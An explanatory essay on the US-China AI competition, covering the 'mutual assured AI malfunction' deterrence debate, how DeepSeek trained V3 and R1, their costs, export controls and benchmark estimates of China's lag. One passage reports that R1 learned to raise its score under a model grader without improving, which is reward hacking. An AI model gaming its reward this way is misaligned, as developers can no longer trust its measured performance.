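### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One of those options is sabotage. In March 2025 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and with Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent superiority. It would threaten to disable the rival's project, and do so if the threat failed. Since all large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, they argued, any state that sought dominance should expect to fail. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side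 attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, gave two reasons why other states would feel threatened by a country that alone had superintelligence. Such a country could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. It could also lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja worried most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, because this could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

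In MAIM, a worried state climbs an *escalation ladder*. The state starts with spying and covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. To make this more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to explain their ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what went on inside them.

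Deterrence was one of three parts of their strategy. *Nonproliferation* meant keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states, because threats might not deter them. *Competitiveness* meant using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, including by making more chips at home. They wanted the United States to compete hard with China, but thought an attempt to win outright would provoke an attack.

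If they are right, the leader cannot turn its lead into dominance, because the closer it gets to a decisive advantage, the more its rival loses by waiting. Aschenbrenner had seen this danger and hoped that a promise not to interfere in China's affairs would defuse it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that such promises could work, and wrote that an American promise of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney looked for a way to make the promise binding. The United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule. Delaney suspected that Washington would not want to constrain itself that much.

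MAIM also conflicts with the security advice of Aschenbrenner and Altman, who urged American laboratories to protect themselves much better. MAIM works only while each side's projects remain exposed to sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper left it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A reply posted under their article said it was both, since AI projects are vulnerable now and states should try to keep them so. It even counted the theft of a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries.

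### When an attack would pay

A simple calculation shows how much MAIM depends on circumstances. A state that is behind should attack if the chance of success, multiplied by the loss it would avoid, is greater than the expected loss from retaliation. The table uses invented numbers and counts being dominated as a loss of 100.

| Situation | Chance of success | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Expected cost of retaliation | Does an attack pay? |
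|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is near dominance and its data centres are exposed | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Leader has dispersed or hardened its data centres | 30% | 100 | 30 | 40 | No |
| State that is behind expects to catch up soon | 60% | 50 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Leader has credibly promised massive retaliation | 60% | 100 | 60 | 80 | No |
| Open attack would only delay the project | 60% | 40 | 24 | 40 | No |
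| Covert sabotage would only delay the project | 60% | 40 | 24 | 10 | Yes |

The threat is credible in the first case but not in the next four, where a leader that knew this could carry on. Covert sabotage can be worthwhile even when it achieves little, because it takes little to carry out.

But a credible threat may still fail to deter. In the first case, the leader has a 40% chance of withstanding an attack. If dominance is worth 100 to it, going ahead is worth 40 minus any extra damage from the attack. If the attack would destroy only the AI project, the leader loses nothing by trying, because backing down would also mean losing the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. To make the leader stop, the attack would have to threaten more than 40 in other losses, which would mean hitting much more than data centres.

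*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. A state can deter an action by *denial*, which makes it likely to fail, or by *punishment*, which threatens retaliation even if it succeeds. Denial tends to be more stable, but Abecassis thought that sabotage could only delay an AI project, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate out of control. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other in secret and continued building AI at a slower pace. He admitted that this was a small sample.

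Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that raced anyway. Protecting itself would be expensive and would slow the rival down, and refusing all inspection would reveal its intentions. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would achieve nothing, but it is a much weaker claim than that a bid for dominance is bound to fail.

Delaney estimated the probability of the whole argument, assuming the United States was in the lead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The numbers are one person's guesses, but they show that an argument can be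 unlikely as a whole even when each step seems plausible.

### Objections and replies

AI research is becoming automated gradually, so a dangerous step is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney asked where in this process China was supposed to draw its red line. MIRI added that a company can cross a dangerous threshold unintentionally, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Hendrycks suggested a definite line, which a state would cross by having thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research.

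He and Khoja also argued that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because a government can avoid testing that limit by leaving the grid alone, while an AI company would have to stop partway through its ordinary work, at a point nobody had specified.

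Even a clear line cannot deter a rival if nobody can tell when the rival crosses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a dash to superintelligence. They might also miss a real dash that relied on a new model design. Arnold thinks the fear of acting too late could push each side to strike first, and that spying to monitor a rival would be hard to tell apart from spying to overtake it.

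Hendrycks and Khoja answered that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them by giving states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that a hidden project would be frightening with or without MAIM. But a government that has committed to attack when it sees certain signs will do more harm when it misreads them. MIRI also found the plan circular, because a state needs a credible threat to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat.

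Transparency has the opposite effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that know more about each other take more risks. The two arguments are compatible because teams in that model can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up, while states in MAIM can use it to threaten each other or to confirm that both are holding back. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether the rivals have some way to agree.

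The physical targets may not stay so exposed. Wildeford and Delaney expected that developers could spread training over many sites or put it underground, and that they could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race. They are probably right about the near term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought this vulnerability would not last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers reach dangerous capabilities without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can arrange something easier to verify, so the two pairs may not disagree much.

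The most serious objection to MAIM is that trying to carry out the threat could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney noted that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja thought attitudes would change once governments understood the stakes, and pointed out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

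Several critics have proposed alternatives. The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances, along with resilience, in place of threats of preventive war. In the calculation above, these measures would mostly reduce the loss a state expects from being behind, and therefore its reason to attack.

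In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis suggested moving the red line back to things that outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. He then co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* with Scher and other colleagues. It proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe AI. This proposal faces Aschenbrenner's objection that someone would cheat.

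### What governments did, and what reasoning leaves open

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as a public doctrine by December 2026. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In April 2025 Abecassis wondered why nobody could yet see any threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. But a lack of public signs is weak evidence that governments are not preparing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja observed that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands.

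Governments also don't have to adopt MAIM for its prediction to come true, since an attack by a frightened state would be enough. No such attack on a frontier AI project had become public by then, but this barely tests the theory, which predicts an attack only when a rival seems close to dominance.

Reasoning alone can't show whether a lead of a few months would ever bring a country that close. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind between 2022 and 2025 and saw no sudden jump in capabilities. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that once AI did its own research, even a gap that small could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier technologies suggesting that military strength would still depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. They also point out that a runaway acceleration would make it harder for the leader to control its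 own AI.

If small gaps do become enormous, Aschenbrenner is right about the value of a lead, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts with good reason an attack on whoever holds it. If the gaps stay small, China has little reason to attack American data centres or to accept American terms.

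## DeepSeek R1 as a test case

Until the end of 2024, people argued about the democratic-lead strategy mostly from trends and incentives. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, then provided a real case. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model, and in January 2025 R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Both have open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund last valued at $8 billion. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024, High-Flyer fully funded DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise outside money.

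### How V3 got by on slower chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though slightly behind Claude on practical software engineering. Amodei agreed that V3 came close on some important tasks, but thought Claude was still much better at real-world coding. He was judging a competitor, but DeepSeek's own results also show Claude ahead on this kind of work.

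The slow links of the H800 chips were a particular problem for V3 because its specialised sub-networks, called experts, are spread across many machines. Each token has to travel to the eight experts chosen for it, and the results have to travel back. The engineers found that this traffic would take about as long as the calculations. They avoided nearly all of the delay by limiting each token to four machines, setting aside part of every chip to handle traffic, and having each chip calculate on one batch of data while exchanging another.

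Their other savings had little to do with the links. V3 does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. In trials on two smaller models, the switch changed the training error by less than 0.25%. V3 also compresses the *key-value cache*, a model's running record of the text it has already processed, so it needs less memory to answer questions. Amodei singled out the handling of this cache and the use of experts as real innovations.

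### How R1 learned to reason

Models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. Developers had usually taught them to do this with worked solutions from people. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the Nature paper on R1, describes training a model without those solutions. DeepSeek took the pre-trained version of V3, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it for getting them right, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The resulting model was named R1-Zero.

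At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Software graded math answers by comparing them with the known results, and code by running it against test cases. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning and conclusion in the right places, but nothing graded the reasoning itself.

The training method then compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one were right, it would score almost +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large influence on training.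 The method then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model could change in one step.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its answers also became much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper by the same team, reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. Nobody had told the model to check its work. Presumably answers that included checking were right more often, so training made checking more common.

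R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a small bonus for keeping to one language. Next, it had the improved model answer a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original pre-trained V3 on all of these examples. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which used both checkable problems and other models' ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

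All this hardly changed R1's performance in mathematics, and its final AIME score was 79.8%. It mostly made R1 a better assistant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model answers general requests, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero scored 24.7%.

Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 and thought it essentially replicated o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek took about four months to catch up, and it then published its method. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of his essay, a commenter asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The commenter had a point, because R1-Zero showed that a lab with a strong pre-trained model and enough checkable problems could cheaply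 teach the model to reason without human-written solutions.

The method, however, needs a reliable way to mark answers. When DeepSeek used another model as the marker for too long, R1 learned to score higher without getting better. V3's pre-training data also included web pages with many answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not added these on purpose, but they are relevant to the wider accusations of distillation against it.

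### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
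| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The famous figure of about $5.6 million is therefore the price of one successful training run for V3. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and any failed attempts at earlier models. The rent included in the figure covers some of the cost of the hardware, but a company that owns its chips has to buy them first. Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's whole stock implies a price of $20,000 a chip. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, about seven times as much as the run.

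The number of hours is plausible. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the 250 billion operations per token it reported elsewhere, training would have taken 3.7 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would have had to perform about 390 trillion operations a second, or about 40% of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a large training run. As Amodei pointed out, outsiders can check the size of the model but not the number of tokens. They therefore still have to take part of the figure on trust.

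DeepSeek did not publish R1's training cost until the Nature paper came out in September 2025. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* called the figure the company's first estimate for R1. The headline is easy to misread because the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained. The figure also omits pilot experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

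### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. According to The Edge Singapore, the company lost $589 billion in market value, more than twice the previous record loss for an American company, which was also Nvidia's. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* attributed the sell-off to worries about increased competition.

The $5.6 million figure had been public for about a month when Nvidia's shares fell, so the fall was not an immediate reaction to news about costs. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer. He called the fall baffling because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. Nvidia's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it is a poor measure of how far China is behind.

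### Four readings of the same result

R1 is good evidence that the 2022 export rule had a large loophole, but much weaker evidence about what a tighter rule would do. Some people concluded that export controls had failed because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models after two years of them, but Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, told a congressional committee that officials had recognised the problem with these adapted chips by December 2022 but did not act until the following October. Nvidia disclosed sales to China of more than $9 billion in the year to October 2023, though nobody has published the share that came from H800s and A800s.

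This assumes that DeepSeek told the truth about its hardware. Allen noted that the H100 was never legal to sell to China, so DeepSeek could not have reported using any without admitting to a breach of American law. It would probably have reported H800s even if it had used H100s.

Amodei favoured a second reading, that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were a mixture of H800s bought before the ban, H20s (a weaker chip that was still legal) and H100s that must have been smuggled in. Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many, and expected their advantage to grow much larger once they installed the next generation of chips.

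Others thought scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Liang gave them some support in his 2024 interview, where he said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Amodei disagreed, because he thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. V3's design suggests each side was partly right. With faster links, the engineers would have had much less reason to work so hard on network traffic. But 8-bit arithmetic, a compressed cache and a network of experts save money on any chip, and DeepSeek had already used the last two in V2, its previous model.

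Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was not unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by an amount worth another factor of two. A model like V3 should then cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is consistent with eight times V3's $5.6 million, or about $45 million. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for considerably less money, but that the savings were far smaller than people were claiming.

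The fit depends heavily on Amodei's guesses. In 2020 his own team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 30% of what the American model did, or $13 million if the American one cost $45 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend easily. Amodei had good reasons to think progress had sped up since 2020, and the old estimate left out improvements in hardware and engineering. But nobody outside Anthropic could check what Claude had cost.

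Most of these readings are compatible. V3 could have been on the normal cost curve even if slow links forced some of its savings and DeepSeek had stocked up on chips before the rules tightened. Only the first and second conflict, because they imply different outcomes once the old chips were no longer enough.

### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek released V4, its next major version, on 24 April 2026, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026). The larger of the two V4 models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a technical primer. It has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 and uses about a third more per token. DeepSeek said V4 was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading American models, as The Next Web reported in *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*.

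By then DeepSeek was trying to move to Chinese chips. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei's chips had proved good enough for refining a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with the much harder job of training. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its basic software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In November TechNode relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips (*DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its smaller models, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips for its customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

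This supports the view that the controls needed time to work, at least for chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote in October that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and expected it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Rewriting software for a less familiar chip takes a lot of work, and DeepSeek would have less reason to do it if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted. But Shan and Patel also mention pressure to build an entirely Chinese system, so the shortage may not be the only reason for the move to Huawei.

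But the shortage did not clearly make DeepSeek's models fall further behind. In January 2025, Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, and in April 2026, DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind. These estimates suggest that the gap shrank, but Amodei was arguing that DeepSeek's success was overstated, while DeepSeek was advertising a new product. If Amodei overstated the gap by two months and DeepSeek understated it by two, the gap was five to eight months both times. Independent test scores are a better guide than either estimate.

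Even an unchanged gap is a problem for the democratic-lead strategy, which depends on a chip shortage leading to worse models. It gives those who thought the controls had failed a better argument than R1 did, because by 2026 DeepSeek could rely less on chips it had bought before the rules tightened. If V5 really is trained on Ascend chips and performs well, that will strengthen their argument and cast doubt on Amodei's view that Chinese chips would not compete any time soon. If V5 is late or disappointing, that will be evidence that the controls work, but slowly.

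DeepSeek kept finding ways to save compute. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation for each new token as V3.2, an earlier model, and 10% as much memory for its cache, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. But the company, which had no plans to raise money in 2024, was expanding its staff, computing capacity and fundraising by August 2026, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported. Amodei had predicted that companies would use any savings this way, and the expansion counts against the idea that scarcity had taught DeepSeek to manage without large amounts of compute.

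Another of his predictions has held up less well. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models in early 2025 only because this kind of training was new and they could still make large gains on a small budget. He expected this period to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. But more than a year later DeepSeek was still competing, and in August 2026 it released the final version of V4-Pro to regain ground against fast-moving rivals in China.

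### Why one company cannot show a trend

DeepSeek was a reasonable stand-in for China in January 2025, but a poorer one by August 2026, when it was behind other Chinese companies. Following DeepSeek alone could make China seem to be falling behind when another Chinese company had overtaken DeepSeek.

R1 also became famous because it was surprising. Chinese models that arrived late or fell short did not move the stock market, so a debate that starts from R1 relies on an unusually good result. R1 came out a few months after OpenAI had introduced a new kind of training in which a few hundred thousand dollars bought large improvements. A four-month gap in reasoning models at that point is weak evidence about the gap in work that takes far more compute.

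Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without export controls. It might have released the same models sooner, much better models, or less efficient models of about the same quality. The controls could have delayed China's progress by a year or hardly at all, and R1 would look the same either way. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring many models over several years and comparing the results with changes in chip supply.

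## Measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models

Tracking the gap over several years requires a scale that covers both old and new models, which is hard to build because a test that separates this year's best models is usually too easy for next year's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For each test, Epoch estimates how able a model must be to score 50% and how steeply scores rise around that point. It then finds the level of ability that best fits all of a model's results, so it can rank two models that took different tests. The scale has no natural zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

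By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and always by four to 14 months.

### Turning points into months

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, 5 points takes a little over four months to gain. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so the same gain would have taken them ten months.

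Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, has the highest score of any Chinese model in the data that Epoch collected on 1 September 2026. It scored 157.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 162.5. That difference of 5.2 points is equivalent to 4.4 months. Release dates give a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly less than Kimi K3, came out 5.3 months before it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored slightly more, came out 4.4 months before it. Kimi K3's score is less certain than this agreement suggests, because Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equivalent to four months.

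When the frontier speeds up, the same gap in points represents a shorter lag, but the gap also widens unless the follower speeds up too. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, The Epoch Brief, gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, about 17 points above Kimi K3. The top score had risen by more than 11 points in the five months since Fable 5, about twice the usual rate of 14 points a year. At the faster rate, 17 points is a lag of about seven months. The usual rate would give 14 months, which is far too long.

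Release dates can be used to estimate the gap in months without assuming a rate of progress. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to beat Kimi K3's score, was eight months old when Fable 5.2 came out. China was therefore at most about eight months behind then, and less if any Chinese laboratory had improved on Kimi K3 since the summer. Some of the 17 points may also come from changes in the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, and by November Epoch had it at 169.

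The same effect explains why two figures from Epoch AI seem not to match. Epoch found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. But between November 2025 and April 2026 the top score rose at about 20 points a year, and at that rate the same gain takes less than five months. Zvi Mowshowitz described this effect in *On Kimi K3*, where he put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that more progress now happened in each month.

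### The half-life of the lead

Measuring the gap with a single model is noisy, so it is better to use many. The *half-life* of the lead is the time within which Chinese models have matched half of the results that American models reached first. The table is based on each record that an American model set between September 2024 and February 2026, and the first Chinese model to score at least as high. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI.

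| American model | Released | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
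| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |

The median of these ten lags is about six and a half months. Chinese models matched half of the records within six months of the record-setting model's release and all of them within ten. These figures slightly overstate how quickly Chinese models catch up, because the table leaves out the later records of GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which no Chinese model had matched by 1 September. If all three turn out to take longer than the median, the median of all thirteen lags will be 7.2 months. A figure of six and a half to seven months is about as precise as the data allow.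 For example, Qwen3-235B Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 points, and if it had fallen just short, that lag would have been six months instead of 3.8.

The lag did not shrink over this period. The first five pairs average 6.5 months, and so do the last five.

The lag shrank most in 2024, from more than a year to around half a year. In June the best Chinese model in Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored just below the original GPT-4, which was almost 15 months old. Joe Tsai's estimate that April of a two-year lag was too high, but not absurd. By September a newer Qwen model had overtaken GPT-4o, which was only four months old. China caught up so fast partly because American scores had hardly moved for a year after GPT-4, so a gain of less than 4 points matched more than a year of American progress. The lag then stayed at around half a year until at least the summer of 2026, though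 Fable 5.2's jump may have lengthened it since.

On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek was falling further behind American models, although the estimates that Amodei and DeepSeek gave for V3 and V4 had suggested it was catching up. V3 scored between American models that were three and a half and six months old, while V4-Pro scored between models that were eight and a half and ten and a half months old. China as a whole kept pace because Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had moved ahead of DeepSeek.

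### Tests that developers had not seen

The US government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro through nine tests in five fields: cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical model resembles Epoch's but works with individual tasks. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

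pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI scales the abilities so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, a gap close to Epoch's estimate. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro had looked about equal to models only two months old, and the six-month difference is due entirely to the choice of tests.

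Two software tests show where the difference arises. SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs, is public, so developers can practise for it and their training data may contain the answers. V4-Pro scored 74% on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, models rewrite a program in another language. V4-Pro scored 44% on that test and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The wider gap on PortBench fits the suspicion that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests, but does not prove it. PortBench may simply be harder, and American developers can also practise for public tests.

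CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it has a stake in the findings. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which puts it six months behind. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. The measured gap depends heavily on the test, as the selection of CAISI's results below shows. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model available only to selected users.

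| Test | Task | Public or private | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | Public | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7% | 80.1% |
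| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into working attacks | Public | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models score close to full marks on the mathematics and science tests, which researchers call *saturated*, so the small differences between them mean little. Someone who read only these results, in the top half of the table, would conclude that China had caught up.

Harder tests soon become easy for new models. ExploitBench separated the two models well in July, but OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 100% on it and 98% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath. Since no model can score above 100%, ExploitBench can still show Chinese models catching up with GPT-6 Astra, but it cannot show the next American model widening the gap.

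### Gaps in per cent

The best-known claims that the gap has nearly vanished express it as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", but warned of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. It put the American lead at 2.7% as of March 2026, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

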